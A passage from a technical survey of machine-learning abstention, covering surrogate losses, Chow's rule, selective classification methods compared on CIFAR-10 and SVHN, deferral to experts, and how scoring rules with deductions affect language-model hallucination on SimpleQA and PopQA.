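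In effect, each example appears twice, once with its true label and once labelled "abstain" with weight 1 − c. At c = 0.2, an input with label probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 then has probabilities of 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for those labels and 0.44 for "abstain", so the model abstains. If the first label had probability 0.9, its share would be 0.5 and the model would answer. This again reproduces Chow's rule.

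Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed the cross-entropy version in 2020. Cao and colleagues proved that any ordinary loss calibrated for k + 1 classes can replace cross-entropy, and that the penalty may vary with the input. Even on an input whose label is certain, cross-entropy training pushes the model towards a probability of 1/(2 − c) for the label and (1 − c)/(2 − c) for abstaining. When c is small, these probabilities are nearly equal, so a small error in the scores can make the model abstain. At c = 0.05, for example, they are 0.513 and 0.487.

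Mao gives an example in which treating abstention as an extra class requires more complicated functions than using a separate abstainer. Inputs are spread evenly over a disc. Below one straight line the two labels are equally likely, and above it a second line separates them perfectly. If these lines are the horizontal and vertical axes through the disc's centre, the best policy abstains on the lower half, for a loss of 0.5c, or 0.1 at c = 0.2. A linear predictor and a linear abstainer are enough to produce this policy.

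Suppose the model uses three linear scores: u for "positive", −u for "negative" and a third for abstaining, where u is the horizontal coordinate. The model abstains where the third score is at least |u|. This region is a wedge with its point on the vertical axis, so it can't match a half-disc. Mao fixes the steepness of every score at 1. If the third score decreases straight down the disc at that slope, the best height for the wedge gives a loss of about 0.136.

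The example depends on the limit on steepness, so it applies to models whose weights are limited in size, as they are under the usual penalties on large weights. A third score ten times as steep widens the wedge almost to a half-disc and gives a loss of about 0.11, and still steeper scores bring the loss as close to 0.1 as we like.

### Many classes and a separate abstainer

The separate abstainer was harder to extend beyond two classes. In *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, Ni and colleagues (2019) derived a condition that a joint loss for predictor and abstainer must meet to be consistent, and concluded that general losses would rarely meet it. They left open whether any consistent loss of this form exists. They also gave abstention rules based on confidence scores and proved that these agree with Chow's rule. A NeurIPS reviewer (2019) remarked that the paper's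 joint losses were worse in its experiments as well as in its theory.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, answered the question. They study joint losses of the form

ℓ(h, y) e^(a) + Ψ(c) e^(−a),

where ℓ is an ordinary classification loss for the predictor and Ψ is an increasing function of the price. (Their general version has two further constants.) Suppose the predictor is already as good as it can be on some input, with an expected loss E. The whole expression is then lowest at a = ½ ln(Ψ(c)/E), so the model answers when E is below Ψ(c). Chow's rule answers when 1 minus the largest class probability is below c. The two agree at every price only if E depends on nothing but the largest probability.

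This requirement is easy to meet with two classes, because one probability determines the other, but with three it rules out cross-entropy. The lowest expected cross-entropy for an input is the entropy of its class probabilities. That is 0.67 for an input with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and 0.95 for one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both inputs have a 0.4 risk of error, but if the threshold Ψ(c) is 0.8, the model answers the first and abstains on the second.

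Mao and colleagues found three losses that pass the test. One is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the true label. Its lowest expected value is 1 minus the largest class probability, so Ψ(c) = c works. The other two are variants of the hinge and margin losses. All three give consistent joint losses, which settles the open question, but none is convenient for training. The mean absolute error is hard to optimise, the hinge variant doesn't fit the usual output layer of a neural network, and the margin loss isn't convex.

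### Training in two stages

Their second method avoids the problem by training the predictor first, with cross-entropy or any other consistent loss. It then freezes the predictor and trains only the abstainer, on

1{h is wrong} e^(a) + c e^(−a).

The first term raises the loss for answering where the predictor is wrong, and the second raises it for abstaining. If the frozen predictor has risk ρ on an input, the best score is a = ½ ln(c/ρ), which is positive exactly when ρ is below c. At c = 0.2, a risk of 0.05 gives a score of 0.69 and a risk of 0.5 gives −0.46. The abstainer therefore learns to answer only when the predictor's risk is below the penalty c, which is the best rule for a fixed classifier. The same method works when abstaining is an extra class, by freezing the scores of the k labels and training only the score for abstaining.

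The second stage needs examples that the predictor still gets wrong. A large network may classify every training example correctly. The first term is then always zero on those examples, so the loss keeps falling as a rises and the abstainer learns to answer everything. Training the second stage on examples held out of the first avoids this.

Mao's thesis compares the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographed house-number digits). The networks were standard image classifiers. The table gives the penalised loss on each dataset, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

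| Method | CIFAR-10, c = 0.05 | CIFAR-100, c = 0.15 | SVHN, c = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, cross-entropy | 4.48 | 10.40 | 1.61 |
| Extra class, generalised cross-entropy | 3.62 | 14.99 | 2.16 |
| Separate abstainer, one stage | 3.64 | 14.99 | 2.22 |
| Extra class, two stages | 3.22 | 9.54 | 0.93 |
| Separate abstainer, two stages | 3.31 | 9.23 | 0.94 |
| Abstaining on everything | 5.00 | 15.00 | 3.00 |

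Two-stage training had the lowest loss on every dataset. Using a separate abstainer or an extra class made little difference, so the wedge problem probably matters little for large networks. Two one-stage methods had a loss of 14.99 on CIFAR-100, almost exactly the loss from abstaining on every photograph, so they had learned very little that was useful there.

Mao explains part of this by the number of classes. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error, and Mao's bound for generalised cross-entropy grows with the number of classes. At the setting used in the experiments, it is about 2.3 times looser than the bound for cross-entropy with ten classes and 5 times looser with a hundred. That fits the result on CIFAR-100, but it doesn't explain why generalised cross-entropy did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and worse on SVHN, which also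 has ten classes. The bounds are loose in any case. With cross-entropy at c = 0.05 and no gaps, a surrogate excess of 0.001 guarantees only that the penalised excess is at most 0.062, which is more than the loss of 0.05 from always abstaining.

Two-stage training seems to do better because it is easier to optimise: it can use cross-entropy for the hard part of the job. Mao also credits its success to being both consistent and realizable-consistent. That seems a less likely reason, because the one-stage separate abstainer has both properties too, and it did worst or nearly worst on two of the three datasets. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the one-stage extra-class losses are not realizable-consistent, and asked for a loss with both properties.

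Mao leaves a plain confidence threshold on the frozen network out of the table because Cao and colleagues had already found it weaker than the one-stage losses. The table therefore doesn't show whether a trained abstainer is better than a threshold on the same network.

### Deferring to an expert

When a model abstains, the input often goes to an expert, such as a person or a larger model, and that expert may also be wrong. In learning to defer, the model can answer or hand the input to one of several experts. Handing an input x with true label y to expert j incurs a penalty c_j(x, y). Abstention with a fixed penalty is the special case of one expert whose penalty is constant.

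Mao suggests a cost that combines a fee with a charge for the expert's errors. Suppose a radiologist costs 0.05 when right and 1 when wrong, and misreads 4 per cent of routine scans and 20 per cent of scans showing a rare condition. The expected cost of deferring is then 0.088 for a routine scan and 0.24 for a scan showing the rare condition. If the model's own risk is 0.15 on both, it should defer the routine scan and classify the other itself. No fixed penalty for abstaining gives this result, because the model's risk is the same on both scans.

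The extra-class surrogate extends directly. The model has one extra score for each expert, and the loss is

ℓ(y) + Σ (1 − c_j(x, y)) ℓ(k + j),

with the sum running over the experts. A training scan that the radiologist read correctly counts towards "defer" with weight 0.95, and one that the radiologist misread has weight 0. Training therefore needs the expert's answers on the training examples, or some other way to work out the cost of each. Mao proves bounds for a fixed class here too, for any costs between 0 and 1, and a two-stage version for predictors that already exist.

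Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, train all the models together with the router that chooses between them. Each model has a penalty for running it, and the loss is the penalty of the model that answers, plus 1 if the answer is wrong. In a cascade, the router tries the models in order, and the penalties add up. If the penalties for three models are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, an answer from the third adds 0.26 to the loss. Running the third model therefore lowers the expected loss only if it reduces the chance of error by more than 0.2 compared with stopping at the second.

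The surrogate is a hinge loss for each model, weighted by the probability that the router picks that model. With k classes, a confident wrong answer has a hinge loss of k/(k − 1), so the surrogate multiplies each running cost by the same factor to keep errors and costs in proportion. When the router picks a model directly, without a cascade, the excess loss for T models is at most T(k − 1) times the excess surrogate loss. That factor is 27 for three models and ten classes.

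### Predicting numbers

An extra class is no use in regression, where the possible answers are numbers and not a list of labels. A separate abstainer still works. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* trains a predictor h and an abstainer a on

(h(x) − y)² ℓ(a, −1) + c(x) ℓ(a, +1),

where ℓ is a loss for two classes, +1 for answering and −1 for abstaining. A large squared error pushes the abstainer towards abstaining, and a high price pushes it towards answering. If ℓ is calibrated and always above zero, minimising this loss gives the variance-based abstention rule from the first section. The requirement that ℓ stay above zero has a practical side. An untrained predictor makes large errors everywhere, so the abstainer may start by abstaining on every input. With a hinge loss, the weight on the squared error can then fall to zero, and the predictor stops learning from those examples.

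## Do neural networks trained to abstain beat a simple confidence threshold?

The surrogate losses in the previous section use a fixed penalty c for each abstention. The best-known ways of training a neural network to abstain instead use a coverage target or a coefficient that the user tunes. Researchers compare them with a baseline that needs no special training. It takes an ordinary classifier, whose softmax layer turns the network's scores (logits) into class probabilities, and answers only if the largest probability is above a threshold. This largest probability is called the softmax response.

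To reach a target coverage, the user sets the threshold from the scores of held-out images, which don't need labels. A threshold set on training images can miss the target. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) set a threshold that accepted 75 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, but it accepted only 64 per cent of the test images, probably because a network is more confident about images it has trained on. With 5,000 held-out images, the true coverage is within 1.9 percentage points of the target with probability at least 0.95.

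The softmax response is hard to beat. Monte Carlo dropout runs each image through the network 100 times, with random units switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. In the same experiments, Monte Carlo dropout got 2.92 per cent of its answers wrong at 90 per cent coverage, while the softmax response got 2.89 per cent wrong.

### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet adds a second output g(x), between 0 and 1, that says how much each example counts. For a target coverage ω, its main loss is

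R + λ max(0, ω − φ)²,

where φ is the average of g over the examples and R is the average cross-entropy weighted by g. The total loss gives equal weight to this expression and to the ordinary cross-entropy of a third, auxiliary output that has to classify every example. Without the auxiliary output, the network concentrates on a fraction ω of the examples before it has learned useful features, and overfits to the wrong ones.

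The coefficient λ sets how strictly the network keeps to its coverage target ω, not the penalty c for each abstention. Above the target, extra abstentions add nothing to the coverage penalty. Below it, lowering coverage further adds 2λ(ω − φ) per unit of coverage, which grows with the shortfall. In the earlier example, where risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1/2 and selective risk is φ/4, the best coverage satisfies 2λ(ω − φ) = 1/4. At λ = 32, the value used in the experiments, coverage falls 0.4 percentage points short of the target, and at λ = 1 it would fall 12.5 points short. Meeting a target of ω = 0.7 corresponds to c = 0.35 in this example, whatever λ is. Someone who knows only c has to guess ω, and train another network if the guess is wrong.

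Squaring the coverage shortfall prevents the all-or-nothing behaviour that a linear penalty produces with selective risk. But *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) points out that SelectiveNet only gives each example a soft weight during training, without deciding whether to answer it. At test time, it answers if g(x) is above 0.5, so a network with g(x) = 0.7 for every input would meet a 70 per cent coverage target in training and then answer everything. The paper proposes sampling yes-or-no decisions during training in a way that still allows gradients, while Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the threshold on held-out images after training.

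### The deep abstaining classifier

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, add an abstention output to the k classes. Let a be its probability, and let q be the probability of the true label after rescaling the k class probabilities to sum to 1. The loss is

(1 − a)(−ln q) − α ln(1 − a).

The first term is cross-entropy, discounted when the network abstains. The second charges for abstaining, and α sets how much.

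This α is not Chow's penalty either. If the network knows the true class probabilities of an input, and their entropy is H, the loss is lowest at a = 1 − α/H, or at a = 0 if H is below α. So a depends on the entropy and not on the risk of error. For example, at α = 0.5, the network answers an input with class probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, because a is 0.26 and the best class gets 0.45. It abstains on an input with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because a is 0.47 and the best class gets 0.32. The risk of error is 0.4 for both inputs.

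Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that a fixed α also leads to collapse during training, with the share of abstentions going to 0 or to 1. If α is close to zero, the abstention output quickly takes all the probability, the gradients vanish and the network stops learning. Otherwise the network keeps fitting the training labels, even random ones, until cross-entropy on each example is so low that abstaining no longer lowers the loss. In their experiments the share of abstentions dropped steeply at epochs 60 and 120, when they halved the learning rate.

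They train for 20 epochs without abstention, then start α at a small value and raise it after every epoch. This prevents the collapse to always abstaining but not the collapse to never abstaining, so they also use validation data to decide when to stop training.

One test used STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 10 per cent of the training images smudged and randomly labelled. The abstaining network learned to abstain on almost exactly the smudged images, but its risk-coverage curve closely followed that of an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. Another test randomised the labels of every monkey image. The ordinary network often mislabelled monkeys with a confidence above 0.9, which no reasonable threshold catches. The abstaining network abstained on about 80 per cent of the monkeys and had a small but consistent advantage.

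The larger gains came from using abstention to clean the training data. With 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, an ordinary network reached 85.4 per cent accuracy. A new network trained without the examples that the abstaining network flagged reached 90.7 per cent. Discarding exactly the corrupted examples gave 91.0 per cent. The final network answers every input, so the result provides little evidence about whether a trained abstainer beats a threshold.

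### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. The network splits a stake of 1 between the k classes and a reserve a. A bet on the right class pays o times the amount staked, the other bets are lost, and the reserve comes back unchanged. Maximising the expected logarithm of the final wealth is the same as minimising

−ln(p + a/o),

where p is the stake on the true class.

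Here the coefficient o does correspond to Chow's penalty c. If the network knows the class probabilities, it should hold back the whole stake exactly when the largest probability is at most 1/o, which is Chow's rule with c = 1 − 1/o. Liu and colleagues prove that the network should never hold anything back if o is above k and should never bet if o is below 1. These limits correspond to c = 1 − 1/k, the ceiling from the first section, and c = 0.

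For o above 1 and up to 2, the best reserve is r(x) × o/(o − 1), capped at 1. At o = 2, the network holds back 0.2 of its stake when the risk is 0.1 and 0.8 when the risk is 0.4. Up to the cap, the reserve ranks inputs by r(x), as an ideal softmax response does. With a penalty c for abstaining, a user could abstain when the reserve exceeds c × o/(o − 1), which is 0.2 at c = 0.1 and o = 2. For larger o, the reserve can rank inputs differently from r(x). At o = 6, an input with two possible classes of probability 0.6 and 0.4 has a reserve of zero, because betting on both classes always makes a profit. If the remaining 0.4 is spread over nine classes, the risk is still 0.4 but the reserve is 0.48.

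Liu and colleagues try many values of o and keep the one that does best on validation data, rather than using o to represent the penalty for abstaining. They then set a threshold on the reserve to reach the coverage they want, so one trained network serves every coverage, whereas SelectiveNet needs a separate network for each target coverage.

Collapse happens here too, and on CIFAR-10 every network with o below 6.3 learned only to abstain. A network that cannot yet tell the classes apart gets a lower loss by abstaining. At o = 2.2, always abstaining gives a loss of ln 2.2 = 0.79, while guessing evenly among the ten classes gives ln 10 = 2.30. Once the class probabilities are close to zero, so is the gradient that would train the network to classify. Training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs prevented this collapse.

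### The results on CIFAR-10

A fourth method, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), also has an extra class for abstaining. After some ordinary training, it repeatedly mixes each example's label with the network's own prediction. If the network keeps giving the label a low probability, the label's weight t falls, and the abstention class gets weight 1 − t. This weight depends on the network's predictions for each example, so the user doesn't set a penalty c, whereas the extra-class loss in the previous section used the weight 1 − c for every example.

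The table gives each method's error rate, in percent, on the CIFAR-10 test images it answered. All four methods used the same version of the VGG-16 network.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | – |
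| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | – |

At 90 per cent coverage, the trained methods make 16 to 33 per cent fewer errors than a confidence threshold, but at c = 0.1 the threshold alone achieves at least nine tenths of their reduction in penalised loss. Answering everything with the ordinary network gives a loss of 6.79 per 100 images. At the best coverage reported in the papers, the loss falls to 2.84 with the softmax-response threshold, 2.69 with SelectiveNet and 2.43 with Deep Gamblers.

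Part of the remaining difference exists before either network abstains. Deep Gamblers makes 67 fewer errors than the ordinary network on all 10,000 test images. At 90 per cent coverage it makes 63 fewer, because the 1,000 abstentions remove about as many errors from Deep Gamblers (415) as from the ordinary network (419). At 95 per cent coverage, though, abstaining removes more errors from Deep Gamblers (280) than from the ordinary network (247).

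On SVHN, the house-number dataset, Deep Gamblers made slightly more errors than the baseline at full coverage (3.24 per cent against 3.21) but fewer at 90 per cent coverage (0.76 against 0.89), so a better classifier can't explain its advantage at 90 per cent. That advantage is about 30 images out of 23,400. Liu and colleagues took their baseline figures from the SelectiveNet paper and estimated their own error bars from neighbouring values of o, not from repeated runs at the same value, so differences this small are weak evidence.

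### A better classifier or a better rule?

Liu and colleagues themselves doubted that the learned reserve explained their results. When they applied the softmax response to a network trained with the gambling loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rejected almost exactly the same images as the reserve did. They concluded that the loss had taught the network a better internal representation of the digits. They suggested that this happens because, with a suitable o, the network learns more from the examples it is sure of and less from doubtful ones.

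In 2023 Leo Feng and co-authors took networks trained with SelectiveNet and Self-Adaptive Training, ignored their learned abstention scores, and thresholded the largest class probability instead. This did better than the learned scores at every coverage on every dataset they tried, and required no extra computation. The gains from learned abstention had therefore come from a better classifier, not a better abstention rule. They also argued that an extra class for abstaining can make a network overfit to easy examples, and added a term to the loss that penalises spread-out class probabilities.

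*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* then compared 18 methods, including these combinations, on 44 datasets of images and tables. Earlier comparisons had covered at most seven methods and ten datasets. No method was clearly the best, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The tests could have missed a small gain, but a gain too small to show up on 44 datasets is a poor reason to train a separate network for each coverage target. The benchmark compares methods at a target coverage, so it doesn't directly test them under a fixed penalty for abstaining.

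Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) defend training for abstention in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*. They agree that SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers beat thresholding only marginally, but blame how those methods set up the problem. For each class, their own method looks for the largest region of inputs that contains few examples of other classes. It abstains on inputs outside every region, without learning an abstention rule.

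Suppose x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the label is positive with probability x. If joint error is limited to 1 per cent, the best regions are x above 0.9 for "positive" and x up to 0.1 for "negative", which give a coverage of 0.2. If the regions for two classes overlap, the method gives the overlap to one of them. With unlimited data, this lowers coverage by at most 2ε when the limit on joint error is ε, so the method suits users who want very few errors. Gangrade and colleagues report a clear advantage over thresholding at low error limits on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a set of cat and dog photographs.

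*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) still presents SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers as leading examples of trained abstention. The case for training a network to abstain is strongest when confidence is misleading, as with the mislabelled monkeys.

### What separates a selective classifier from a perfect one

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure each classifier against a perfect ordering, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. A network with 93.21 per cent accuracy would then make no errors up to a coverage of 0.9321. At 95 per cent coverage it would still get 1.88 per cent of its answers wrong, because it has run out of right ones. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets 4.55 per cent wrong there, a gap of 2.67 percentage points. They trace the gap to five sources:

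- **Label noise.** Some inputs have no certain answer. In the example with evenly spread risks, a classifier that knows every r(x) exactly still gets 10 per cent wrong at coverage 0.4, where a perfect ordering gets none wrong. More labels per image help to identify such inputs, but they can't make the answers certain.
- **Capacity.** A small network misclassifies inputs that a larger one would get right. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, larger networks came closer to the perfect ordering.
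- **Ranking.** The confidence score may put risky inputs ahead of safe ones.
- **Sample size.** A threshold or an error rate that comes from n examples is off by an amount of order 1/√n.
- **Optimisation and shift.** Training may stop short of the best network, or the test data may differ from the training data. The gap widened steadily as they corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images more heavily, and it also appeared when a cancer detector met slides from a different hospital.

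Rabanser and Papernot state that the gap is at most the sum of these terms, but the inequality fails for some bad classifiers. Suppose 30 per cent of inputs are positive, nothing distinguishes them from the rest, and the classifier always answers "positive". The gap at coverage 0.3 is 0.7, but the label-noise term is 0.3 and the capacity and ranking terms, as the paper defines them, are both zero. The terms are still a useful guide to what to fix, but they don't account for the gap exactly.

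Of the five, ranking is the only one that an abstention method can change directly. Recalibration mostly doesn't affect it, because any adjustment that keeps confidences in the same order accepts the same inputs at a given coverage. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, can reorder inputs when there are three or more classes, but seldom does. In experiments on CIFAR-100 with three network designs, temperature scaling made the confidences much more accurate but barely changed the gap. Self-Adaptive Training narrowed the gap slightly, and averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most.

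This result applies to coverage targets. With a fixed penalty for abstaining, confidence scores must be accurate as well as correctly ordered, as the overconfident classifier in the second section showed. Temperature scaling can therefore reduce the loss without changing the ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot also suggest testing whether the ranking can improve by training a second model to predict, from the network's internal features, which answers will be wrong. If the second model does no better than the network's own confidence, the ranking has little room to improve. A separate abstainer learns from the same kind of signal, so the test also indicates whether training one is worthwhile. In their experiments, only Self-Adaptive Training and the averaged networks predicted their own errors reliably.

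### Better scores for the same network

*Know When to Abstain* asks which score an existing network should use. It treats abstention as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the answer is right and that it is wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the likelihood ratio: how common an input like x is among the right answers, divided by how common it is among the wrong ones. If the error rate at full coverage is e, this ratio equals

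((1 − r(x)) / r(x)) × (e / (1 − e)).

The ratio rises as r(x) falls, so thresholding it is equivalent to Chow's rule. At e = 0.0679 and c = 0.1, the classifier should answer when the ratio is above 0.66. The largest softmax probability ranks inputs in the same order if it accurately estimates the chance of being right.

When that estimate is poor, other scores may order inputs better. One is the difference between the two largest logits, and temperature scaling doesn't change how it orders inputs. Others use the network's internal features to compare an input's distance from training examples the network got right with its distance from those it got wrong. The distance can be measured to the nearest neighbours in each group or to a normal distribution fitted to each group. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100. Lower is better. CLIP is a model trained to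 match images with captions, EVA is an ordinary image classifier, and DistilBERT is a small language model that here predicts the ratings of product reviews.

| Score | CLIP on ImageNet | EVA on ImageNet | DistilBERT on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 9.08 | 3.32 | 12.2 |
| Logit difference | 4.83 | 2.33 | 12.4 |
| Logit difference and nearest neighbours | 3.98 | 2.31 | 12.0 |
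| Logit difference and normal distributions | 4.13 | 2.26 | 12.2 |

For CLIP, replacing the softmax response with the logit difference nearly halves the area without retraining. Adding distances helps CLIP further but makes little difference to EVA, and on the reviews no score is much better than the others. The gains on images persist when the test sets also include sketches and corrupted photographs. The experiments compare only scores for already trained networks, so they don't show how the new scores compare with Deep Gamblers or SelectiveNet.

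Like the second training stage in the previous section, the distance scores need labelled examples that the network still gets wrong. The logit difference doesn't. None of these scores are probabilities, so a user with an abstention penalty c can't compare them with 1 − c. Instead, the user can compute the penalised loss at each threshold on labelled held-out data and keep the threshold with the lowest loss.

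## What happens when language models are penalised for wrong answers?

A language model answers questions by generating text, so it can abstain by writing "I don't know". Models often hallucinate instead, producing a plausible but false statement. In November 2025, three chatbots gave three different wrong answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?", including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace such guesses to the way developers train and score models. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question.

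### Why models guess

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. They compare generating statements with deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training text, and the other half are drawn uniformly from E plausible errors. Any language model can make this decision by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E.

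Suppose the model accepts an error. That error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test statements, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated errors as to the rate of misjudged statements. This leads to the bound

generated errors ≥ 2 × misjudged statements − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how often the model and the training text produce the statements that the model accepts.

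For a birthday that never appears in the training text, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. No pattern separates the right date from the wrong ones, so the model can hardly do better than chance on the yes-or-no task and, by the bound, few of its replies can be correct. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, and next-word training pushes δ towards zero. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, which is the Good–Turing estimate from the section on clean labels.

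Later stages of training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual scoreboards discourage it because they report accuracy, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the penalised loss, this corresponds to c = 1 and t = 0, so abstaining is never worthwhile. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies from 1 to 10. Under its marking guide, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

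### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results on it for two of the company's models. The table also shows each model's average score per 100 questions under several deductions for a wrong answer. Deductions of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds t of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No deduction | Deduct 1 | Deduct 3 | Deduct 9 |
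|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it makes almost three times as many errors. Out of every 100 questions, it answers 51 more than GPT-5-mini and gets only two more right, so it is the better model only for someone who would accept extra answers with a 4 per cent chance of being right. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the deduction for a wrong answer is more than about 0.04 points.

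A model scores higher than one that always abstains when the share of its answers that are right is above t. That share is 22/48, or 46 per cent, for GPT-5-mini and 24 per cent for o4-mini, so with a deduction of 1 both score lower than a model that never answers. A classifier that followed Chow's rule with accurate probabilities would never have a negative expected score, because it can always abstain. But neither model had been told about a deduction, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have taken one into account.

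### Putting the deduction in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, suggests adding a sentence that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the preprint gives this deduction as 2, but the formula gives 3. With a deduction of 2, the break-even probability would be 2/3, so a model that followed the instruction would abstain when its answer had a 70 per cent chance of being right, even though answering would gain 0.1 points on average.

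The 2026 article uses the correct value and mostly states the rule in another form, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and an error earns nothing. This is the same score on a different scale. Kalai and colleagues find this form easier to understand, because a model that gets 75 per cent credit for abstaining should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

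No model can score best under every penalty if questions don't state the scoring rule, because guessing freely works better when the penalty for wrong answers is low and abstaining more often works better when it is high. A single model can adapt to both cases when the question states the rule. Kalai and colleagues re-ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to show this. With no rule in the question, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. When the question said that only right answers would earn credit, it got 21.8 per cent right and 76.7 per cent wrong, and overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2 per cent right.

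The change also shows that GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on questions it would probably have got wrong. It answered a further 61.7 per cent of the questions and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, so the answers it had been withholding had about a 9 per cent chance of being right, compared with 43 per cent for the answers it gave before the change.

A larger test used four models, each alone and with a simple check. With the check, the model answers the same question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average score per question on SimpleQA, first without the check and then with it.

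| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Deduct 1, not stated | Deduct 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason not to use it. With a deduction of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raises every model's score. Telling the model about the deduction also raises the score without the check, by 0.20 for Grok 4 but only 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro. For three of the four models, the check alone raises the score at least as much as telling the model about the deduction, and for GPT-5 the gain is nearly twice as large.

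Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improves accuracy when the question states that there is no deduction. In this case they replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two replies and always answer, so the result does not measure abstaining.

With deductions of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero on their own, which is worse than never answering, even though the question included the rule.

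### Do models act on the deduction?

In the four-model test, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one, but not by the right amount. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the stated deduction for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 and asked each model how confident it was. The confidence figures were often informative, yet the models kept answering when the deduction was high. Abstaining whenever the stated confidence fell below the break-even point would have avoided much of the loss.

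Models can also abstain too much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of items at a stated confidence threshold of 10 per cent. That would be correct only if GPT-4o had less than a 10 per cent chance of answering each of those items correctly. In another study the paper cites, models made better choices about whether to answer when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. This suggests that the models can do each step but don't reliably combine them.

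Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested the response to different point schemes on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. If a right answer earns α points, an error loses β and an abstention earns γ, Chow's conversion from costs to a price puts the break-even probability at

(β + γ) / (α + β).

The table shows what GPT-5 mini did under four schemes. The coverage figures are approximate and follow from the published error rates.

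| Right / wrong / abstain | Answer if p is above | Coverage | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.418 |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.014 | 0.75 | 0.445 |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.994 | 0.69 | 0.425 |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 0.43 | 0.285 |

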